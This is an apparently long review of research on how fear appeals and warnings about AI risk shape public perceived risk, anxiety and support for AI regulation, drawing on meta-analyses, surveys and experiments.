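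Under the model, a person who hears a warning makes up to two judgements. She first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect her. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there and does nothing. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, meaning whether a remedy exists and would work. Witte splits efficacy into response efficacy, which is confidence in the remedy (sunscreen prevents skin cancer), and self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to use it (I can remember to put it on).

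As long as a person's perceived efficacy outweighs the threat she perceives in a warning, she tries to control the danger, and the more threatened she feels, the harder she tries. Once the threat outweighs efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. She might avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating her. Witte calls the point where this switch happens the critical point.

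Warnings can fail when people don't think they are in danger. In 1988 US officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not think radon was dangerous or thought their own homes had less of it than average. With nuclear power, people are afraid but don't know what they could do about the risk. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments reassured the public that their own reactors were safe. But in a French poll near two nuclear sites, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

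### One warning in two versions

A hypothetical warning about AI could have a short and a long version. The short one says that AI systems more capable than people may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows how to control them, and that some of the scientists who developed AI think such systems could kill everyone. The long one adds that aircraft makers already have to prove their products are safe before selling them, that the same rule for AI would let inspectors stop a dangerous system before release, and that calling a representative's office takes two minutes.

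A nurse who reads either version rates the threat as serious, say 7 out of 10. The short version offers no remedy, so she judges efficacy from what she already believes and, remembering how little Congress did about social media, rates it 4. Because threat outweighs efficacy, she tells herself that people have always predicted the end of the world and puts her phone away. The long version raises her efficacy rating to 8, above her threat rating, so she makes the call.

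| Version of the warning | Threat | Efficacy | Response under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder, without a remedy | 3 | 4 | Acts on the danger, without much urgency |
| Short version | 7 | 4 | Avoids the subject or denies the danger |
| Long version | 7 | 8 | Acts on the danger with more urgency |

The milder version in the first row shows why the model worries campaigners. Without a remedy, a more frightening message can produce less action than a gentler one. (The scores only illustrate the order of events. Witte says that people weigh threat against efficacy subjectively and gives no common unit for the two.)

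Denial also makes survey answers hard to interpret. If someone tells a pollster that AI is unlikely to kill anyone, either the warning never convinced them or it frightened them so much that they pushed it away. A question about perceived risk cannot separate the two. The same ambiguity affects the poor ranking of extinction messages, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death.

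The model fits AI less well than it fits sunscreen use. Individuals can't test AI systems themselves, so the remedy requires collective action, to which each person can contribute only a vote or a phone call. Someone can be sure that safety tests would work but also sure that her call will change nothing. Witte also classes angry protest by people living near a reactor as a way of managing fear, whereas campaigners for AI rules would count a protest as a success.

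### Whether frightening messages backfire

Researchers have tested fear appeals for more than sixty years, mostly on health, and several meta-analyses have averaged the results across experiments. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 127 articles with 248 samples and 27,372 people. People who saw a fear appeal moved 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35) further towards its recommendation than people who saw a milder message or none. If half of the comparison group accepted the recommendation, about 61% of the fear-appeal group would accept it.

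Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they did not. This supports the claim that a fear appeal achieves less without a remedy, but not the stronger claim that it backfires and leaves people less willing to act than if they had seen nothing.

In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages had no measurably different effect from moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05), so there was no clear sign of a point at which more fear does harm. The interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, though, so a modest backfire is still possible.

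An average can also hide experiments that backfired. In Smalec and Klingle's study of messages about bulimia, which was included in the meta-analysis, the effect was −0.60 when the message gave people little confidence in the remedy and 1.40 when it gave them a lot. Each figure is based on 22 people. In a much larger study by Wong and Cappella, with about 280 people in each comparison, the threat had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). Neither result establishes a general rule, but the larger study suggests that a fear appeal without a remedy can fail completely.

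Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, applied stricter criteria, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without it |
|---|---|---|---|
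| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies of behaviour | 0.31 | none found |

The avoidance and denial that Witte describes do occur. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals combined with low efficacy produce the most defensive responses. Some people therefore turn away from a frightening message, but it persuades enough others that its average effect is usually positive.

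A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), examined which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective. Across 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Telling people that the remedy works strengthened the appeal, with an effect of 0.35 against 0.18 for messages that left this out. Telling people that they were capable of carrying it out added no detectable effect. The evidence on that point is thin, because only one of the 84 papers varied the two kinds of information independently. The meta-analysis also reuses about half of the samples from the 2015 one and shares an author with it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

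For a campaigner who wants AI regulated, this would mean saying more about why safety tests would catch a dangerous system than about how easy it is to call Congress. Many listeners will need persuading, since most Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively.

How far these findings apply to AI is uncertain. Four-fifths of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health, and about half of the samples were people aged 18 to 22. Fear appeals about cancer had an effect of 0.55. For the environment and society, the category closest to AI, the effect was 0.06, which would move acceptance from 50% to about 52%. That figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable differences between topics. They also found that fear appeals for a single action worked about twice as well (0.43) as those for a lasting habit (0.21), which is more encouraging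 for a petition.

Scholars still disagree about whether to use fear at all. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute that resurfaced in 2018, in which one side argued that fear provokes defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. Even Dolores Albarracín, an author of both large favourable meta-analyses, advises against relying on fear alone. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín says teaching people the skills they need will probably work better in most contexts.

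The timing of fear may matter as well as its strength. *Dynamic Fear in Fear Appeals* reports an online study in which Chinese citizens read about ground-level ozone. Those whose fear rose and then fell were more likely to protect themselves and less likely to deny the message. Ending a warning with a remedy is meant to reduce fear in this way.

### Fear and hope about AI

In a survey experiment on emotional appeals about AI, a master's student at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fear article covered only these dangers, the hope article focused on promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

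The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fear article's readers rated existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it extremely low. However, readers found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect.

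The articles ranked differently on support for regulation. The student asked whether people would support a federal agency for AI, modelled on the one that approves drugs and medical devices. All three articles raised support above the control group's level, and the hope article raised it most. But the differences among the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope raises support more than fear does. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about a sixth of a standard deviation.

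The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more hopeful were less likely to want a pause. Older people and women were more supportive, whatever they had read.

These results make sense if people judge an agency and a pause by different standards. An agency appeals to people who think it would work, and readers of the hope article had more confidence in regulation and found their article more credible. A pause is more drastic, so people may accept it only if the danger seems great enough. Someone who has just read about promising safety work has less reason to support one.

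Across the experiment, people who felt more fear were more likely to support the agency, and so were people who thought regulation would work. This fits the meta-analyses, in which fear appeals work best when they include a remedy. A campaign would not have to choose between fear and hope, although the mixed article, which tried to combine them, did not clearly outperform the others.

The student warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the statistical analysis was messy. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so the hope article might have done well because of a good example or a clearer style. Repeating the experiment with several articles for each emotion would help rule that out.

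Another difficulty is that the student randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings, so people who felt afraid may already have differed from those who did not. Climate research shows that emotions and policy views can be closely correlated even when a message changes neither. In an experiment with 1,654 people reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), five emotions accounted for 47% of the variation in support for climate policy. Yet the letters, which were meant to make the future vivid, produced no significant differences in fear, hope, guilt or motivation.

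Results also depend on which word is used for a feeling. In a British survey of 418 people, those who felt fear about climate change supported more action on it, while those who felt dread supported less. Dread may be closer to the hopelessness that Witte associates with low efficacy, but a survey cannot show whether the dread came before the lower support.

### Anxious citizens and angry ones

*Anxious Politics* (2015), by the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian, describes experiments on immigration, terrorism, disease and climate change. To make people anxious about immigration, Albertson and Gadarian asked some participants to list what worried them about it, while others listed whatever came to mind. Everyone could then browse news stories. Anxious people looked for more information, but they gave more of their attention to threatening stories and remembered those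 better. Witte's model, by contrast, would suggest that frightened people without a remedy look away.

When the threat was a disease outbreak, anxious people also put more trust in medical experts and were more willing to accept protective measures that restrict civil liberties. Albertson and Gadarian argue that on issues the parties already fight over, anxiety tends to help whichever party voters think handles the issue better. AI may be more like a disease outbreak for now, since about half of Americans agree with neither party on it. If so, anxiety about AI would lead people to trust experts more and support protective rules, though this could change if voters came to see one party as better at handling AI.

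The two lines of research are compatible because they involve different demands on people. A health campaign asks people to change their own behavior, such as by giving up smoking, and they can avoid the effort by denying the risk. People who are anxious about a political issue have to do little more than agree that someone else should act. A frightening warning about AI could therefore plausibly raise support for regulation in a survey but leave the same people unwilling to campaign for it.

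The same news can make people anxious or angry, and the two emotions have different effects. People tend to feel anxious when a threat is uncertain and outside their control, and angry when they can name someone to blame. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Americans soon after the attacks of September 2001, Lerner and colleagues (2003) prompted some participants to feel fear and others to feel anger. The frightened participants gave higher estimates of the risk of terrorism and planned more precautions than the angry ones, who were more supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas.

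Anger also does more than anxiety to motivate political action. Valentino and colleagues (2011) found that anger was more strongly linked than anxiety to taking part in US election campaigns.

A warning that presents AI as a technology nobody fully understands would be more likely to make people anxious, while one about executives who knew of a danger and released the product anyway would be more likely to make them angry. By analogy with the terrorism study, anxious people might prefer safety tests and angry people might prefer fines. Angry people might also rate the danger as lower, in which case a study that measured only perceived risk would miss most of the message's effect.

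### How researchers measure anxiety about AI

Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) found that 61% of 1,690 US adults surveyed in July 2026 agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, though only 21% agreed strongly. It also found that 48% agreed that they were excited about what AI could bring to their lives. The two figures total 109%, so at least 9% of respondents agreed with both statements.

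The 61% is much higher than the 23% of Americans who chose "nervous" from a list of emotions in 2023. Anxiety may well have grown, but the questions also differ. Agreeing with a statement an interviewer supplies takes less conviction than picking one word over several others.

In the American Psychiatric Association's annual poll (2026), 53% of respondents were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technologies, including AI, up from 44% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI barely changed over the same period. People who were already concerned might have started to feel worse about AI. But the Association's question also covers other technologies, so the nine-point rise cannot be attributed to AI alone.

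Academic studies often use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. Respondents rate 21 statements from 1 to 7, and a higher total means more anxiety. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives an example from each of its four parts:

- learning to use AI ("Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious")
- losing jobs to it ("I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job")
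- becoming dependent on it ("I am afraid that an AI technique/product may make us dependent")
- humanlike machines ("I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary")

A high score on the scale can come from a student who dreads learning new software or from a translator who expects to lose work. Some statements also don't clearly separate anxiety from perceived risk. A bus driver close to retirement could agree that she is "afraid" AI will replace someone's job without feeling anxious. None of the four parts is about extinction, so the scale is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a warning about it.

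Most research on worry about AI focuses on work. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a review of the psychological effects of AI, cites a 2024 report in which 41% of American workers worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete. It also describes "Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction", a name that McNamara and Thornton proposed in 2025 for a group of symptoms including helplessness, resentment and a sense of worthlessness, though it is not a recognised diagnosis.

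Other research has linked AI to poor mental health without looking at warnings. PsyPost reports on a survey of 557 US adults by Yu, in which people with more fear of missing out on AI also had more anxiety and depression. The fear might have made them unwell, or people who were already anxious might worry more about falling behind, as they do about other things.

None of these surveys shows that public warnings cause lasting distress, because none compares people who heard a warning with similar people who did not. Experiments can make that comparison, but they usually end within minutes. In the 71 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could check, fear appeals raised people's fear by one standard deviation, a large effect, but this does not show whether those people slept worse a week later. *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* discusses the related question of whether stories about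 AI can by themselves make people anxious about losing their jobs. To find lasting harm, researchers would have to assign warnings at random, measure general anxiety and sleep as well as feelings about AI, and interview the same people again weeks later.

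## How perceived risk turns into support for regulation

A warning about AI can raise support for regulation by raising perceived risk, but only if seeing more risk makes people want more regulation. Experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's measure how much a message changes perceived risk. The effect of perceived risk on policy views is harder to measure, because researchers can randomly assign which headlines people read but not how much risk they perceive. Much of the evidence therefore comes from surveys that compare people who already see a lot of risk with people who see little.

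### People who see more risk want more regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults answered online between May and July. The sample closely matched census figures for age, gender, race, education, income and region.

Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Perceived risk was the average rating of four of these statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots and AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the US, and future generations. Respondents agreed least with the statement about extinction (an average of 3.9) and most with the one about harm to future generations (5.1).

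The measure of support for a slowdown combined responses to three statements about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The measure of support for bans combined responses to statements about banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and the development of sentient machines. Average support was 4.8 for a slowdown and 4.7 for bans, a little above the scale's midpoint of 4.

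| One standard deviation more of | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Each figure is in standard deviations and controls for the other rows, as well as age, gender, race, education, income, politics and exposure to AI. If two people are alike in all those respects but one scores a standard deviation (1.6 points) higher on perceived risk, that person's support for a slowdown will on average be about 0.8 points higher on the seven-point scale, and their support for bans about one point higher. The differences associated with each kind of trust are much smaller.

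Support for slowing AI development tends to be higher among people who trust government and lower among people who trust AI companies. People who think government can regulate AI have a reason to ask it to, while people who trust the companies may see no need. Trust in companies made no clear difference to support for bans once the analysis included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that this trust may affect support mainly by making AI seem less dangerous.

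The result for government is less robust than it looks in the table. Two of the three questions behind it ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to efficacy than to trust. When only the trust question was used, the coefficient fell to 0.08 for both policies. Without any adjustment, people who trusted government more were less supportive of a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust companies and AI. The relationship is positive only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI.

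### The indirect effect

When a message changes policy views by changing perceived risk, researchers say that perceived risk mediates the effect. The size of this indirect effect is

indirect effect = a × b,

where a is the message's effect on perceived risk and b is the effect of perceived risk on support. A message may also change support in other ways, for instance by describing a remedy that people like. Its total effect is the indirect effect plus whatever those other routes add.

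Suppose a warning raises perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a few minutes' reading. Let b be the difference in support for a slowdown, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation difference in perceived risk. If b is 0.49, as in the AIMS survey, and the relationship is causal, the warning raises support by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1 standard deviations. This is 0.15 of a point on the seven-point scale. If half the public supported a slowdown before the warning, about 54% would support it afterwards.

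An experiment can easily miss an effect of that size. The last column below shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| a | b | Effect on support | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.20 | about 400 |
| 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.10 | about 1,600 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | about 6,300 |

Even if perceived risk and policy views are linked, an experiment with a few hundred people per group could find that a warning raised perceived risk but find no change in policy views.

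The formula also uses averages, which can mislead. If a warning alarms only people who oppose regulation on principle, a and b can both be above zero across the whole sample even though the warning changes nobody's view of policy. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a related problem when they gave Americans and Germans scientific information about how automation would probably affect jobs. The information made people less concerned on the whole, but it raised demand for government policies among some and lowered it among others, depending on what they had previously believed about the future of work.

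### Why b may be too high

The value of 0.49 describes a difference between people, and it would equal b only if nothing else explained that difference. Confounding could explain some of it. For example, someone who is wary of anything new may rate AI as dangerous and also want to slow it down, even if the perceived danger isn't why they want to slow it down.

Suppose, for illustration, that each standard deviation of wariness raises both perceived risk and support for a slowdown by 0.6 standard deviations, while each standard deviation of perceived risk raises support by only 0.2. A survey that did not measure wariness would find a link of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56 between perceived risk and support, nearly three times the true effect. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in AI and in the companies that make it, which should capture some of this wariness but probably not all.

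Support for regulation may also increase perceived risk. A person who picks up a position on regulation from friends or a political party may then rate AI as dangerous because that fits the position. In a survey that measures both at once, this looks the same as perceived risk leading to support.

The wording of survey questions can strengthen the link between perceived risk and support for regulation, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In the AIMS survey, agreeing indicated more perceived risk on all four risk statements and more support on all three statements about bans, so habitual agreement would raise both scores. One of the slowdown statements was worded the other way round, which may partly explain why its coefficient is lower.

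Recording what people do avoids some of the problems of relying on what they say. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and the economy, and looked at signatures on Change.org petitions as well as stated views.

Randomly assigning people to see a message lets researchers estimate its effect on perceived risk and its total effect on support for regulation, but other factors could still confound the link between perceived risk and support. The Oxford experiment on emotional appeals had this limitation when it examined the link between fear and policy views. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causes and call for experiments that could.

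### When warnings about jobs reach policy views

Experiments on automation have tested whether messages change policy preferences, and the results mostly suggest that alarm does not increase support. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three of these experiments. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports that telling people about workplace automation changed their beliefs about its risk but did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. The change in beliefs therefore does not seem to have been enough to raise policy support.

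In a later experiment, in March 2024, Zhang and Anil Menon randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three texts, in which experts predicted that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the three forecasts taken together modestly increased concern about unemployment but hardly changed views on retraining, a universal basic income and other responses. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable than the nearer dates.

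That result is limited evidence about b, the link between worry and support, because a warning that barely raises worry can barely raise support through worry, however strong the link is. Zhang's earlier experiments are harder to reconcile with the chain because they did change beliefs.

Information about risk may fail to raise support partly because of which policy people are asked about. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) distinguished policies that compensate workers from policies that prevent or slow technological change. In Spain, information about technological risks did not increase support for compensation, but it did increase support for slowing the technology. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes a similar pattern in a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, in which people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies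 that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. People who hear that a technology is dangerous may want to stop it, and may not see retraining as a response to the danger.

Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) presents experimental evidence that fear of automation leads workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills.

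### Trying the technology instead of reading about it

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested the effect of using AI rather than of messages about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office-style tasks. Participants had to improve a badly written email about a workplace dispute, judge two texts for and against a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers randomly encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

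They expected people who saw what ChatGPT could do to fear for their jobs, dislike AI more and therefore want more social protection. The table shows what share of those who had worked without ChatGPT agreed with each statement or thought it likely, and how much using ChatGPT changed that share.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology will replace my job within five years | 19% | −3 points (not significant) |
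| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |

People who used ChatGPT were no more worried about their jobs, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Their support for government-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs rose slightly less, and those increases could be due to chance. They also placed themselves slightly further left politically.

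This contradicts the idea that people support social protection because they feel personally at risk. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought other people would need help. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it fits poorly with their finding that ChatGPT users gave slightly less attention to job losses and to helping the people affected when writing about the job market in their own words.

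There may be a more mundane explanation. One task was about a universal basic income, and half the participants used ChatGPT to work through it. What ChatGPT wrote about the arguments could have influenced these participants' views on social policy, regardless of what they learned about AI.

In the experiment, the share of people who saw AI as a threat to humanity fell by 10.2 points, and the share who wanted the government to limit AI fell by 8.3 points. This fits fairly well with the idea that perceived risk drives support for regulating AI itself. But the drop in perceived threat is unlikely to explain the whole drop in support, because about eight in ten of the people who stopped seeing a threat would also have had to stop wanting limits. Some people probably turned against limits simply because they had found the tool useful.

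### What fear changed in Germany

A yes-or-no question about regulation can hide the effect of fear almost completely. In June 2023, the polling firm FORSA asked 1,506 people aged 14 and over in Germany by telephone whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and about 90% said yes.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the survey answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link answers that help to predict one another and each answer has a table of probabilities. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey, and combined the results. The researchers ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any that would make an opinion about AI the cause of someone's age.

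In the resulting network, fear that AI will become uncontrollable affects views on whether the European Union's planned AI rules are strict enough, and those views affect support for legal requirements. No arrow runs directly from fear to support. Fear accounts for 88% of the variation in views on strictness but only 0.4% of the variation in support.

The table below shows why. Its middle column gives published probabilities taken directly from the network, and its last column combines the probabilities along the path from fear to support.

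| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | EU rules not strict enough | Support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 48% | 91% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 90% |
| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 89% |
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 88% |

Frightened people are much more likely to call the EU rules too weak, while calmer people tend to call them appropriate. But support for legal requirements is almost the same among people who call the rules too weak (93%) and those who call them appropriate (92%). Support is lower among people who call the rules too strict, though 73% of them still want some legal requirements. Fear therefore affects whether people think the EU rules are strong enough, but has little effect on whether they want legal requirements at all.

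Cremaschi and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot establish the direction of cause and effect, and people who think the rules are weak may become more afraid as a result. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules, so most of those who judged the rules knew little about them.

### Choosing between proposals

When nearly everyone in a survey agrees, researchers can learn more by making people choose between options. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 participants from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw pairs of proposals with randomly varied features and chose the one they preferred.

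The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. They preferred government rules to rules written by firms by only about three points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin. The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, although in China it was small enough to be due to chance. It was also much weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs.

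The safety gap was wider among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity. Perceived risk was not one of the randomised features, so confounding is possible. But participants rated the risk before they saw any proposals, so their choices cannot have influenced their ratings.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked whether AI requires regulation, and the average answer was 5.3 out of 7. Other things being equal, people on the "risk" side of the scale scored 0.63 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) higher than people on the "opportunity" side. Bullock and colleagues found a larger difference for one standard deviation of perceived risk, even though Lundgren and Tallberg compared people on opposite sides of the scale. People in the middle were the least supportive, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. This may be because some enthusiasts want rules so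 that AI can succeed, while people in the middle have no strong views on AI or its regulation.

Trust in government made no clear difference to general support for AI regulation in the seven countries. The question was about confidence in government overall, not in its ability to regulate AI, which might explain why the result differs from the AIMS survey's.

### Rules in general, costly rules, slowdowns and bans

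Perceived risk appears to affect support for regulation in general less than support for a slowdown or a ban. We can explain this with a simple model in which each person supports a rule once the danger seems great enough to justify the rule's drawbacks.

In a hypothetical population of 100 people, 5 rate the risk of AI at 1 on a 7-point scale, 10 rate it at 2, 15 at 3, 25 at 4, 20 at 5, 15 at 6 and 10 at 7. A warning then raises one person in five by one point.

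| Proposal | Lowest risk rating at which people support it | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some legal requirements | 2 | 95% | 96% |
| A slowdown | 4 | 70% | 73% |
| A ban on the most advanced systems | 5 | 45% | 50% |
| A ban on all AI | 7 | 10% | 13% |

The warning has the same effect on perceived risk in every row, but its effect on support depends on how many people already saw almost enough danger to accept the proposal. Support can be hard to move because most people already accept the proposal (a ceiling effect), or because the proposal is so extreme that few people are close to accepting it.

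Some evidence suggests that fear and perceived risk may affect support for bans and pauses more than support for other regulation. Fear made almost no difference to support for legal requirements in Germany, while the AIMS coefficients are much larger, and largest for bans. In the Oxford experiment, the fear article had the largest effect on support for a pause but not on support for a new agency. But these studies used different questions in different countries, so testing the pattern would require asking one sample about every proposal.

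Average support in the AIMS survey fits this explanation less well. Bans should be less popular than a slowdown if people think they would lose more from a ban, but support for the two was almost equal. Perhaps people in 2023 expected to lose little from a ban on AI smarter than humans, because it would have taken away nothing they were using, while a slowdown could have delayed products they wanted.

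Polls seldom mention the downsides of regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which sounds to most voters like a safeguard with no downside. The conjoint experiment comes closer to a real tradeoff, because choosing safety often meant passing over a proposal to promote innovation. Still, nobody had to accept higher prices, a lost job opportunity or delayed medical treatment, and even the less popular types of proposal had average ratings above the midpoint.

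Researchers could measure how much of the support remains despite a drawback by asking everyone about the same safety test and telling a random half that it would delay new AI products by a year. They could also randomly assign some people in each group to receive a warning about AI risks. The threshold model predicts that the warning would raise support more among people told about the delay, if support in that group starts out lower.

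## What happens when the benefits are explained too

Hardly anyone hears only about AI's dangers. The companies that warn about their products also advertise them, and an official who calls for safety tests may praise AI's use in medicine in the same speech. If warnings can raise support for regulation, hearing about the benefits might lower it, or might make people more favorable toward AI without changing their support for regulation.

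Many people already have mixed views of AI before they see any message about it. In the German survey of June 2023, Cremaschi and colleagues found that many respondents agreed with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI. People also accept some positive claims about AI more readily than others. When Toscano and Stone showed Americans a statement that AI would bring enormous gains by speeding up science and raising productivity, only 18% disagreed. People were less receptive to the idea that humanity has a moral duty to advance AI.

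### Good news and bad news at the same length

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University ran a survey experiment with about 3,000 US adults. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing more. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, including more accurate diagnoses, safer streets through facial recognition and lessons tailored to each pupil. A third group instead read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects but described what could go wrong, such as students never learning to write and spending more time with devices than with teachers.

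The table shows how far each article moved its readers' answers from those of the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
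| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

(The published figures for the second and third questions are identical, so one pair may be a copying error.)

On the first three questions, the risks article changed people's answers at least twice as much as the benefits article did, and only the risks article changed their views on regulation. The researchers had predicted that the benefits article would make federal regulation seem less important, but its readers became more supportive of developing AI and wanted regulation about as much as before. This is not very surprising, since many optimists about AI also want more regulation.

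People may give more weight to bad news than to good news. But the experiment used only one article of each kind, and the risks article may have been more gripping because it discussed unfeeling robots and surveillance. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule didn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read, so the other two groups may have ended up with more patient people. That could distort comparisons with the control group, though it should matter less when comparing the articles with each other.

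Hoes and Gilardi plot the ratings of people who read only headlines about AI's benefits, but they don't give a figure for how much the headlines changed those ratings, so we can't tell from their article whether good news has a weaker effect than bad news. Participants in Study 3 already thought that AI was more capable of bringing benefits than of causing existential harm, and that the benefits were more likely to arrive within ten years.

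Positive messages about AI may work partly by calming people. In a German experiment with 862 participants, those who read an article about AI's progress trusted AI more than those who read about its risks. In a companion experiment, 868 people got the message from a chatbot instead. The positive version improved their opinion of AI indirectly, by making them less afraid.

### Two messages about electricity

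A preregistered experiment on AI and the environment comes closer to finding that good news lowers support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) analysed the answers of 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. About 430 read nothing, and the rest read a short positive or negative text that cited either a scientist or a news article. Which source was cited made little difference.

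The positive text said AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100.

| Question | Control average | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
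| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Plans to use AI chatbots more | 25.9 | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

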